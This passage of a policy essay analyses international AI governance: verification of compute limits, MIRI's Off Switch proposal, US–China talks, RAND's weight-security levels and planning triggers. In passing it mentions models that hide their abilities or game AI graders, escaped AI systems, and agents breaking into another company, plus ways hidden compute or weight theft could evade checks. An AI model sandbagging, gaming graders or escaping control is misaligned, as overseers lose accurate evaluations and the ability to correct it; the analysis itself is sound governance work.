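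Some middle powers have more leverage. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan supply equipment, materials or chips that advanced AI depends on, and several Asian countries host data centres that Chinese companies rent. Together, they could make supplies conditional on safety inspections, but a country that tried this alone would invite pressure from both sides. Countries without such leverage could strengthen their own networks and train people to judge claims about AI, so they don't have to rely on an ally's intelligence when that ally asks them to support an attack.

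### Signs that the rivalry is getting out of hand

A secret programme would be hard to hide completely. Leading researchers might stop publishing or disappear from their companies, large numbers of chips might go to unknown buyers, and new power stations might serve sites with no known customer. A government might also remove outside evaluators from a company without explanation. Each of these signs could have an innocent cause, so several together would be stronger evidence than any one alone.

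Officials could overestimate or underestimate a model's abilities from its test results. If a rival obtained the research scores of a model that is mainly good at pleasing AI graders, it might wrongly conclude that automated research had begun. A model that hides its abilities could lead its own government to think that the project is still far from the red line. During an arms race, intelligence officers might also not believe that a computer failure was only an accident.

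Even a small risk of such errors adds up. If two governments each have a 2% chance per year of wrongly deciding that the other has crossed a red line, the chance of at least one false alarm is 11% over three years and 33% over ten. Not every false alarm would lead to an attack, but deterrence looks much more defensible for a few years than permanently. A government that stops answering its rival's questions after an unexplained failure would be an especially bad sign, because that is when both sides most need to check what happened.

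## If states agree to limit or share development

Two governments that restrain each other's AI development by threatening sabotage must guess what is happening inside each other's data centres. If they agreed on limits, they could send inspectors, so a false alarm could lead to a visit instead of an attack. No such agreement is close, because the United States opposes any global regulation of AI. But several groups have drafted one, and researchers have worked out a good deal about what inspectors could detect and what they would miss.

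### Four designs

An agreed halt would stop every developer from building more capable general AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. The limit would have ruled out DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. People could keep using existing models, and developers could still build narrow systems such as those for self-driving cars. But the agreement would outlaw research into more capable general AI and forbid anyone to keep more computing power than 16 H100s (a widely used Nvidia AI chip) outside a monitored site. That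 many chips cost about $500,000 in 2025.

A cap would let development continue up to a limit. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which cap the number of operations used in training. The caps range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, a thousandfold difference, and nobody knows how large a run has to be to produce a dangerous model. Two proposals also limit how fast a group of chips may calculate. At 10²⁰ operations a second, a run of 10²⁷ operations takes about 116 days, which gives inspectors time to notice it. A limit on what models can do, like the one OpenAI wants, would target the danger more directly, but one government can't test another's secret models.

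Someone has to check that states keep to either kind of limit, and many proposals take the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as their model. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the IAEA combines accounts of declared nuclear material with inspections, remote surveillance, environmental samples and satellite images. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) drew on the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties for a draft moratorium. An agency created by treaty could have a legal right to enter sites, whereas Karnofsky's IAIA would rely mostly on its reputation.

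In a joint project, governments would pool researchers and chips and forbid anyone else to build the most powerful systems. The usual comparison is with CERN, the European physics laboratory. A joint project would let development continue, while a halt only gives states more time. Members would also have less reason to cut corners to beat one another. But a joint project needs the same inspections as a halt, because a member could secretly use what its scientists learned to run its own programme at home. CERN publishes its results, but this project would have to protect its model weights from its own members. It could split the key that unlocks the weights so that no country could run the system alone. The members would still have to agree on who may use the system and for what, and they should do so before they know how powerful it is.

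### MIRI's case for an Off Switch

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, by MIRI's governance team, describes four ways the world might respond to advanced AI. The previous section compared three of them: light regulation of companies ("Light-Touch"), a "US National Project" and the "Threat of Sabotage". In the fourth, "Off Switch and Halt", states build the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI worldwide, and later use them.

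MIRI prefers the Off Switch because it thinks aligning superintelligence could take decades and that nobody should build it until that work is done. It admits that governments don't yet agree, so it mainly asks them to keep the option of halting. Building an Off Switch doesn't commit anyone to using it, and governments that doubt the danger of misalignment might still want to be able to shut down a terrorist's project or an escaped AI system.

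A halt could have up to three stages. Governments would first deal with any emergency, such as an escaped system, then pause development for months or years while they set up monitoring, and finally maintain a moratorium until developers could show that it was safe to continue. The United States might pause alone at first to show that it was serious. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China paused, it would take perhaps a couple of years for someone else to catch up.

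MIRI objects to each of the other three scenarios. Under Light-Touch, it expects companies to race, foreign states to steal their models, and developers to publish dangerous open-weight models. It doubts that defences could keep up, because biological weapons seem much easier to make than to stop. A US National Project would have to keep its lead, avoid sabotage and war, stop its technology from spreading, control a rapid rise in AI's abilities, and turn its advantage into stable control of the world. If each of these five steps had an 80% chance of success given the ones before it, the plan would have about a one-in-three chance of succeeding (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Threats of sabotage would work only while each side could see and disrupt the other's projects in time. That visibility might require so much cooperation that the result would resemble an Off Switch.

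In its agenda, MIRI rates a halt as low-risk for loss of control, misuse and war, and medium-risk for a harmful, lasting regime. MIRI seems to assume that the halt would work. If Washington and Beijing each suspected the other of cheating, a halt could carry much of the risk of war that MIRI sees in sabotage. The case for building an Off Switch is stronger than the case for using it now because it depends less on how likely misalignment is. But governments have to decide beforehand who can use it and on what evidence, since stopping AI worldwide by mistake would be very expensive.

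### What inspectors could count and check

Koopmanschap and Barten divide verification into tracking new chips, finding existing ones, and checking what known chips are being used for. Tracking new chips is the easiest. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all the most advanced ones, three companies make the fast memory they need, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at fairly few factories could therefore follow each new AI chip to the site where its owner installs it.

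Existing chips are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but had matched only 15% of the total to specific buildings. Much of the other 4.5 million can probably be traced to owners too, which would leave roughly a million chips with no known owner.

Cooling equipment and power use can reveal large sites. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) used satellite images, regulatory filings and a model of the cooling equipment to estimate that one Google site in Nebraska had 237 megawatts of power for computing and the computing capacity of 199,000 H100s. The researchers could only guess that Google DeepMind uses it. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch's warning that even a perfect analysis of a site may not reveal its users. Power records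 can also mislead, because a state could power a secret site without connecting it to the grid. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, and notes that some naval reactors produce that much.

Inspectors can visit a known site, install cameras and measure its power use and network traffic. They can also check from a distance that chips have not moved. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a method that measures how long a chip takes to answer a trusted computer nearby. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres a millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds, including the time for the signal to travel both ways, cannot be more than 1,000 kilometres away.

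Inspectors could check what the chips did by rerunning parts of a declared training run and comparing the results. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) includes this method alongside checks built into chips, measurements taken outside them, and whistleblower programmes. If a developer falsifies 5% of a run, inspectors who rerun 100 randomly chosen segments have a 99.4% chance of hitting at least one false segment (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰). The method is good at catching false declarations, but it doesn't work on undeclared computers.

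Physical inspections are possible now, but they need many people and can't monitor a site continuously. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a judgement that the strictest form of auditing, designed to catch active deception, is not yet feasible.

### How much could stay hidden

Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could find most sites with the power of 10,000 or more H100 chips, as long as the builders don't try to hide them. If they do, inspectors can't rule out sites with the power of 10,000 to 100,000. The 10,000 figure is based on a single analysis, in which a program that looks for data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that. Intelligence agencies may do better.

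They estimate how large a site could stay hidden, but not for how long. The table also shows how long a hidden site would take to reach the lowest and highest proposed ceilings, assuming each H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.

| Size of site, in H100s | How visible it is | Time to 10²⁴ operations | Time to 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Allowed without monitoring in the MIRI draft | 5 years | 5,000 years |
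| 100 | Fits in a 12-metre container | 10 months | 800 years |
| 1,000 | Has cooling like a hospital's or supermarket's | 1 month | 80 years |
| 10,000 | Satellites usually find it unless its builders hide it | 3 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | Hard to hide, but not impossible | 7 hours | 10 months |

A hidden site of 10,000 chips could exceed the lowest limit in a few days. It would need eight years to exceed the highest, but that limit allows training runs 250 times as large as DeepSeek-R1's. A strict limit is therefore safer if everyone obeys it, but much harder to enforce. This is why Scher and colleagues insist on finding existing chips as well as tracking new ones.

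People may reveal a project that satellites miss. If each of 200 staff independently has a 1% chance per year of telling an outsider, the project has a 13% chance of staying secret for a year. With 20 staff, the chance is 82%. A government that could replace most of its researchers with AI would have far fewer potential whistleblowers.

Progress in algorithms is a bigger problem in the long run. According to Scher and colleagues, the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of three each year. After four years at that rate, a developer would need only about 120 chips to do what now takes 10,000, and could fit them in a container or two. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer alone, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing power needed by a factor of 7.2.

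The MIRI draft therefore restricts research as well as chips, although research is much harder to police. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study which found that developers had needed fewer than eight H100s to work out about half of the new methods behind two well-known models. Nobody can find every cluster that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need bigger and more visible computers. The researchers are also few, probably in the tens of thousands.

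Scher lists 28 ways to detect forbidden research or make it less likely, including interviews, sting operations, resident auditors and AI systems that review code. As an example of rewarding whistleblowers, he cites the US financial regulator, which pays them 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. He guesses that a ban would cut work on frontier AI to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. If progress slowed in proportion, even at 10% it would take 40 years instead of four to reduce the number of chips needed from 10,000 to 120. His guess is speculative, and a single discovery like the transformer could invalidate the calculation.

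The draft is also getting out of date, because it assumes that states stop before anyone has AI that can automate AI research. Once such a system exists, its owner can use it to find better algorithms without a large new training run. Inspectors would then have to monitor how people use models as well as how they train them, which inspectors couldn't do for open-weight models already on private computers. Anthropic has warned that it may soon meet its own threshold for accelerated research, which suggests that there isn't much time left for an agreement that monitors only training.

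### Nuclear safeguards and the ozone treaty

Nuclear safeguards show that rival states will let foreign inspectors into some of their most sensitive buildings, and that a treaty can expose a government preparing to cheat before it has a weapon. But physics fixes roughly how much material a bomb needs, and the IAEA uses eight kilograms of plutonium as its benchmark. The computing power needed to reach a given AI capability falls every year. AI computations also leave no residue on a chip like the dust that can reveal when a plant has enriched uranium beyond the declared level.

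The political bargain would differ too, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five countries as nuclear powers and restrains the rest, whereas an AI halt would mainly restrain the countries leading in AI. Members can leave the treaty, as North Korea announced it was doing in 2003, and it tested a bomb in 2006. A country that left an AI agreement with its data centres intact might need far less time to build what the agreement had prohibited. Scher and colleagues think that dismantling the chips and the factories that make them could lengthen that time to a decade or more, but they chose to keep existing chips so that people could go on using AI.

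The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is the more encouraging precedent. Governments tightened its limits in steps, restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and paid poorer countries to switch. An AI agreement could copy all of this. But manufacturers had substitutes for the banned chemicals, so people could keep using refrigerators. No comparable substitute could replace a more capable AI system, and MIRI acknowledges in its agenda that AI will probably be very useful, economically and militarily, right up to the point where development has to stop. Scientists can also detect banned gases in the air, and in 2018 they used such measurements to show that someone was producing one of them again, but no instrument can detect secret AI training from the other side of the world.

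### US–China talks since September 2026

The United States and China already had one narrow agreement, from November 2024, on AI in the command and control of nuclear weapons. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) suggested building on it with official talks about military AI.

At their Washington summit in late September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to hold regular talks on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the White House did not say when the channel would open, which incidents would justify using it, or what each side would have to disclose. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China confirmed both plans.

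US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 10 that he expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026). When the presidents met again in Shenzhen on November 19, Xi called for closer coordination to keep AI under human control. Trump told the regional summit there that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reported that day that officials still had to settle the details of the incident channel.

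Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed on military AI that neither side should launch a major operation without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This could reduce the danger of an accidental war, but outsiders would find it very hard to check, and it doesn't limit how capable AI becomes. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that China's account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but that neither side announced a major breakthrough. Three days before the summit, the United States had tightened its chip controls. The presidents are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

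The incident channel looks like the most useful result so far, provided that the two governments learn about incidents. Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says both would first have to require their companies to report serious incidents. Those reports would have to arrive quickly. Even California's 24-hour deadline for developers to disclose incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury would be slow if an AI agent were attacking a foreign hospital. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official also quoted by VOA, thinks current relations may not allow much more than the September results.

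China says it wants the United Nations at the centre of AI governance, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. This puts China directly at odds with Trump. In 2025 the UN General Assembly decided to create a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue between governments. Neither can inspect a data centre or order anyone to stop developing AI, but the panel could give smaller countries an account of the risks that does not come from Washington, Beijing or an AI company.

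### What each party could prepare

Scher and colleagues propose working towards a full agreement in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. Governments could do much of the early work without foreign consent, such as keeping a register of large groups of AI chips, requiring fast incident reports, and deciding which official may order a developer to stop. In its research agenda, MIRI asks whether a US president who wanted to halt AI development tomorrow would have the legal power to do so. A government should find that out before an emergency. The United States could use export controls for practice, since it already wants to know where its chips end up and could test location checks on them now.

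Companies could keep tamper-resistant records of their training runs and design new data centres so that inspectors can measure what the chips do without seeing secret methods or customers' data. They could also practise stopping and restarting a large run. A company that had never done this would have more reason to resist an order to stop, because it could not predict how disruptive stopping would be.

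Researchers could test whether inspectors would catch cheating. One team could hide a forbidden training run in a volunteer's data centre while another looked for it, and they could publish how often the inspectors succeeded. Researchers also need to define forbidden research narrowly enough that a scientist can tell whether a project is legal. Two governments cannot verify a limit on "frontier training" if they mean different things by it, and unofficial talks can clear up some of these misunderstandings in advance. Tsinghua University's CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, has held 14 rounds of talks on AI and security with the Brookings Institution in Washington since 2019, and the two have published reports on terminology.

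### Objections

Cheating is the most obvious danger, and a halt makes it more tempting in one respect, because a secret project needs only modest progress to take the lead when everyone else stands still. The treaty banning biological weapons had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a large weapons programme after joining it. Supporters of a halt reply that inspections don't have to be perfect. In the earlier example of two states choosing whether to race, good inspections could raise each state's confidence in the other well above 50%, the level at which holding back becomes the better choice. This reply works if leaders think superintelligence would endanger them too, but not if they expect secret success to bring permanent dominance. An agreement therefore depends on persuading leaders of the danger as well as on counting chips.

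A long halt would also delay medicines and higher incomes. If better AI would prevent 5% of the world's roughly 60 million deaths a year, a ten-year halt would result in 30 million deaths that AI could have prevented. With about 8 billion people alive, the halt would still save more lives than it lost if it cut the risk of human extinction by more than about 0.4 percentage points. Scher and colleagues consider even a 10% risk unacceptable, so they would easily accept that exchange, but someone who puts the whole risk at 0.1% could not. A failed halt would be the worst result, because people would lose the benefits and still face the danger.

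Critics also worry that an authority able to monitor chips and researchers everywhere could become oppressive and impossible to remove. Scher and colleagues accept that parts of their plan could be abused this way, but answer that without an agreement, one to ten people might control superintelligence. This comparison is fair if superintelligence is close, but weaker if it is decades away, because the surveillance would start immediately. The draft also gives the United States and China the first seats on its governing council, and other countries may doubt that the two would ever give up control. Legislatures could limit the danger by restricting inspectors to AI work, letting courts review their searches, and publishing how often inspectors use their powers.

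Ending a halt could be as dangerous as having none. If factories kept making chips and the world's computing power doubled every year, developers would have 32 times as much at the end of a five-year halt and could all rush to use it at once. States could prevent this by capping chip production during the halt and raising the training limit in small steps afterwards, with a safety review before each one. A joint project could also take the first steps while other developers waited.

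Scher and colleagues suggest lifting restrictions only when alignment researchers have a years-long record of success and experts agree that their methods work. Those conditions are sensible but vague, so governments that wanted to resume could declare them met, while those that feared falling behind could deny it indefinitely. Negotiators should therefore agree at the start on who will judge the evidence and what happens if the judges disagree, since neither side will know then which answer it will want.

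## Finding measures that help on every pathway and testing a plan

Nobody knows yet whether states will agree to limit AI, governments will take over its development, or a few companies will keep racing. Planners should therefore look first for measures that would still be worth having if their guess about the pathway is wrong.

### Comparing measures across the pathways

One way to do this is to ask, for each pathway, what would change if a measure were already in place. Here is one set of answers for eight measures. "Mixed" means that a measure helps in one way and does harm in another.

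| Measure | Wide spread | Single leader | Close race | Rival state programmes | Agreed limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting weights | Little: people can soon download similar models | Helps: preserves the lead | Helps: keeps new rivals out | Mixed: blocks theft, but may push a rival towards force | Helps: keeps systems from outsiders |
| Outside evaluation | Little: nobody can check every copy | Helps: tests the leader's claims | Helps: gives rivals a reason to believe each other | Little: secrecy keeps evaluators out | Helps: supplies evidence for lifting the limits |
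| Incident reporting | Helps: warns defenders | Helps: reveals faults before wider use | Helps: all companies learn from one failure | Helps: a rival is less likely to mistake an accident for an attack | Helps: shows where limits are too loose |
| Verification tools | Little: too many sites | Little: the leader has no agreement to check | Helps: confirms that rivals are waiting | Helps: reduces guesswork | Helps: limits fail without them |
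| Defensive uses of AI | Helps: speeds up repairs | Helps: lets the leader protect others | Helps, if companies share the tools | Mixed: the same tools can prepare an attack | Helps: inspectors can search more data |
| Safety research | Little: users can remove safeguards | Helps: makes good use of the lead | Helps, if it keeps up with new models | Helps, if the states share it | Helps: makes it possible to end the limits |
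| Emergency authority | Little: no single developer to stop | Helps: can stop a dangerous project | Helps: can stop everyone at once | Harms: officials could seize projects and speed them up | Helps: can enforce a halt |
| Limits on concentrated power | Little: many people already have AI | Helps: restrains the leader | Helps: restrains the winner | Helps: restrains whoever commands the project | Helps: restrains the inspectors |

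Incident reporting is the only measure that clearly helps on all five pathways. It is also fairly cheap, but companies do it badly. thezvi's *What Also Happened* criticises OpenAI for being slow to tell the public about the organisations its models had affected. The company had notified dozens of them but published only anonymised summaries. The newsletter also cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were together looking into tens of thousands of security incidents. With so many incidents, a reporting rule needs a severity scale, or regulators will miss the few dangerous ones.

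Outside evaluation is much less useful if it covers only the companies that volunteer for it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI in the United States, DeepSeek in China and Mistral in Europe. Evaluators who work only inside Anthropic and OpenAI would learn nothing about those three companies.

A planner can also attach rough numbers to the table. Suppose the chances are 25% for wide spread, 10% for a single leader, 35% for a close race, 20% for rival state programmes and 10% for agreed limits. Incident reporting does 1 unit of good on every pathway, so it is worth 1 whatever the chances are. Emergency authority does 3 units of good on the single-leader, close-race and agreed-limits pathways, nothing if AI spreads widely, and 4 units of harm if states are rivals. It is worth

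3 × 0.55 − 4 × 0.20 = 0.85.

If ten percentage points of probability move from the close race to rival state programmes, the value of emergency authority falls to 3 × 0.45 − 4 × 0.30 = 0.15. Someone unsure what governments will do should therefore hesitate over emergency authority but not over incident reporting.

Repairing a measure can be better than dropping it. If the law let officials stop a project but never direct it or take it over, the harm might fall from 4 units to 1. With the original chances, emergency authority would then be worth 1.65 − 0.20 = 1.45, more than incident reporting.

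### The five security levels

Protecting model weights does well in the table, and Karnofsky repeatedly arrived at it in his *detailed discussion of important, actionable questions for the most important century*. The usual scale for this protection comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, for which the American research organisation RAND (2024) interviewed more than 30 experts and listed 38 ways to steal a model. The scale has five security levels, and each describes the security a system needs to withstand a more capable kind of attacker than the one below.

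| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Software updates, multi-factor login, basic access control |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights stored only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups and disgruntled employees | Few people with access to the weights, software that makes copying hard, two independent layers of defence |
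| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers, who can mount more than 100 a year | Isolated storage, hardware that limits how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | The few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

An attacker needs only one way in, such as bribing an employee, finding a forgotten copy of the weights, or plugging in a $180 USB cable that gives full remote control of a computer. Even excellent software security does not make up for poor vetting of people with physical access, such as cleaners.

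The number of layers matters because their effects multiply. If each layer has a 50% chance of stopping an attack, the attack gets through two layers 25% of the time, four layers about 6% of the time and eight layers about 0.4% of the time. This multiplication holds only if the layers are independent. If one administrator's password opens all eight, they protect no better than a single layer against an attacker who has it.

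Limiting how fast data can leave works because the weights of the largest models take up terabytes. At 100 kilobytes a second, copying one terabyte takes about 116 days, which gives guards time to notice. Some of the experts thought this measure would hardly disturb legitimate work, while others thought it would be both ineffective and very disruptive.

They disagreed even more about the top of the scale. Some believed SL3 measures would stop anybody, while others believed no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

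Since then, a non-profit called the SL5 Task Force has tried to make it possible. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, drafted requirements for withstanding an operation by the equivalent of 1,000 experts with years and up to $1 billion to spend. Developers would train and use their most sensitive models on a network with no outside connections. The weights would sit in inner enclaves, where physical limits on bandwidth would prevent theft even if every other defence failed. The task force wants companies to have this option by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to activate it within six months of deciding to. Companies would have to start now, because nobody can add the right buildings and chips at short notice.

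### Where developers stand

In May 2025, Thiergart guessed in *Security* that most leading companies were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. A 2026 commentary, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, put them broadly at SL3. Both are informed guesses, because companies don't publish their security levels. If these guesses are right, the best AI systems have reasonable protection against criminals but not against a determined foreign government.

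Even that may be generous. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an unauthorised group got access to Claude Mythos Preview through a contractor in April 2026, on the day Anthropic launched its limited release to defenders. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* describes how three researchers in India broke into the ChatGPT accounts of some OpenAI users, including employees. They had failed to exploit a flaw with Claude Opus 4.8, but Anthropic released Opus 5 that night and they succeeded with it the next day. The attack took less than three days, and one of them estimated he would have needed two to three months without AI.

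They did not steal any weights, but the case shows a problem with how people use the scale. RAND defines each level by the attacker it withstands, so when AI lets a criminal gang do what only a state could do in 2024, a company that has kept all its SL3 measures may no longer be at SL3.

The timetable is also tight. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap sets July 1, 2027 as the target for a strong majority of its planned security improvements. In the same document, Anthropic considers it plausible that its systems could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. The model weights could therefore become far more valuable several months before those improvements are in place. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were practical within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes to measure how much such networks would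 slow its staff, though these lacked equally strong physical security.

### What security costs and what it leaves open

Stronger security slows research. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI isolated its research systems more strictly and expanded monitoring. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. At SL5, a company might be unable to spread one training run over several distant sites, because it would have to move large amounts of data between enclaves on encrypted drives.

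The burden on staff could be just as large. Thiergart thinks US security clearances take too long for AI companies, which also employ many foreign researchers. She expects that dividing information as strictly as secret government programmes do would reduce productivity too much, and that few engineers would move to a desert to work beside a data centre. In a close race, a company that adopted these measures alone could fall behind within weeks.

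*AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that markets will not provide enough protection, because the company pays for each extra layer while most of the benefit goes to society. It also argues that only governments can supply some of what SL5 needs, such as counterintelligence against foreign spies. Both points are good reasons for public money and shared facilities. But government help also gives officials a foothold inside the companies, which could move the world closer to rival state programmes. A government could limit that risk by offering vetting and threat warnings without asking for a say in what a company trains.

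SL5 also reduces openness, because a model on an isolated network can't easily serve customers and fewer outside researchers could study it. Restrictions can also hinder defenders. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Hugging Face used open-weight models to investigate its own breach because the safeguards on closed models misclassified its work as an attack. SL5 therefore makes most sense for the few systems that could automate AI research or help make weapons, with looser rules for the rest.

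Rivals can copy a model without stealing its weights. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a better one. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that US agencies accused six Chinese AI companies of doing this on a large scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. An employee could also reveal a research method in a short conversation. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) lists 44 ways to obtain such methods and proposes a separate five-level scale for them, because no company can lock them in one place. How long protecting weights delays rivals therefore depends on how quickly they can copy the model in other ways or rediscover the methods behind it.

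### Merging projects or keeping them apart

Some measures that look good on their own conflict with each other. For example, merging the leading companies would ease the race between them but concentrate power. These invented figures show how a planner might weigh the two risks.

| Option | Catastrophe caused by racing | Lasting seizure of power | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate companies in a severe race | 20% | 2% | 22% |
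| Full merger | 8% | 10% | 18% |
| Full merger with strong limits on its leaders | 8% | 5% | 13% |
| Separate companies under the same binding limits | 12% | 3% | 15% |

A merger beats an unrestrained race here only because racing creates a 20% risk. If that risk were 10%, the separate companies' total would be 12%, and an ordinary merger would make things worse. The totals also treat the two disasters as equally bad. Someone who thinks people could eventually overthrow a dictator should give a seizure of power less weight.

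The merger with strong limits has the lowest total, but it depends on safeguards that its own leaders might dismantle. A company that controls the most powerful AI would also be hard to break up, while separate companies could still merge later if binding limits failed. The choice should therefore give some weight to which option leaves more choices open, as well as to the totals.

### Slowing the cautious without helping the reckless

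Slowing careful developers lowers action risk but can raise inaction risk. Karnofsky noted that the people one would most want in charge of AI are also more likely to heed calls for caution, which makes them less likely to develop it first.

Suppose a cautious developer has an 80% chance of building transformative AI first, with a 15% risk of catastrophe, and a reckless one has a 20% chance, with a 40% risk. The overall risk is

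0.8 × 15% + 0.2 × 40% = 20%.

A campaign now persuades only the cautious developers to slow down. Their risk falls to 5%, but the reckless developer's chance of being first rises to 40%. The overall risk is 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 40% = 19%, so the campaign has achieved almost nothing. If the reckless developer's chance rose to 50%, the overall risk would be 22.5%, worse than before. But if a law slowed everyone equally and the chances of being first stayed at 80% and 20%, the overall risk would fall to 12%.

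Who has to obey a rule can therefore matter more than how strict it is. But some reckless developers would slow down even if the rule didn't cover them, because they rely on distilling the leaders' models and would have less to copy if the leaders released less. A planner should find out how much a developer depends on the leaders before assuming that it will race ahead.

### Setting triggers in advance

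A planner can put off settling these conflicts by using triggers. A trigger is an agreement that a named person will take a certain step by a certain time if someone observes a certain sign. People find it easier to agree on a trigger before they know whom it will hurt.

OpenAI's monitoring has a trigger of this kind. When the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

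OpenAI also acted before it had proof that Astra was dangerous. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on August 7 that the company could not rule out critical hacking abilities and had paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded on September 1 that the model had crossed the threshold. By acting before it reached that conclusion, the company gained 25 days of protection. Pausing without proof is reasonable whenever the pause does little harm compared with the danger. If a pause does 1 unit of harm and would prevent a loss of 50, it is worthwhile at any probability of danger above 2%.

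Measures that take longer to activate need earlier triggers. The best public models recently gained about 19 points a year on Epoch's index, so a company that needs six months to activate SL5 should start at least 10 points below the level it considers dangerous. If the rate of progress doubled, it would have to start 19 points below that level.

Here is how a planner might use triggers to choose between the conflicting measures. The exact numbers matter less than fixing them beforehand.

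| Sign | Response |
|---|---|
| The leaders are within three months of one another, and AI has doubled the pace of research | Seek the same binding limits for all of them, but no merger |
| Two companies break those limits within a year | Prepare a merger, and put limits on its leaders' power in place first |
| One developer is more than six months ahead | Drop the merger, restrain the leader's power and have it spend the lead on safety |
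| A reckless developer outside the limits comes within three months of the leaders | Shorten the others' waiting periods and move effort to defence |
| Anyone can download a model with a dangerous ability | Stop paying to guard older models with that ability, and pay for repairs |

The near tie of late 2026 and METR's finding that Anthropic's pace had doubled in a year almost match the sign in the top row, so this planner would now push for common limits.

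Many companies already have some version of this. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with published policies that tie safeguards to capabilities. The weak point is that the developer judges itself, as Anthropic does with its thresholds, and thezvi complains that Anthropic's 2026 policy has no clear red lines. A developer that dislikes the required response can also avoid running the test that would trigger it. An outside evaluator should therefore run the test on a fixed date.

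### Testing a plan with a tabletop exercise

In a tabletop exercise, people act out a crisis to see whether a plan works. They play company leaders, officials and rivals, and each has some information that the others lack. A facilitator announces events, such as a theft of model weights, and decides the results of the players' actions. Observers record where the players abandon the plan and why. The organisers then change one thing and run the exercise again.

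One well-documented example is Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game in which teams lead rival states and AI companies, invest in research and respond to one another over several rounds. Shahar Avin, Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues developed it, and their paper *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) draws on the experience of facilitators who had run 43 games over four years. Races tended to destabilise the simulated world. Players often reached international agreements but struggled to make them last, and unexpected crises could greatly change the course of a game. Cybersecurity was critical, which fits what Karnofsky found when he worked through scenarios on paper. But the designers had decided that players could steal from one another, so this match is weaker evidence than it looks.

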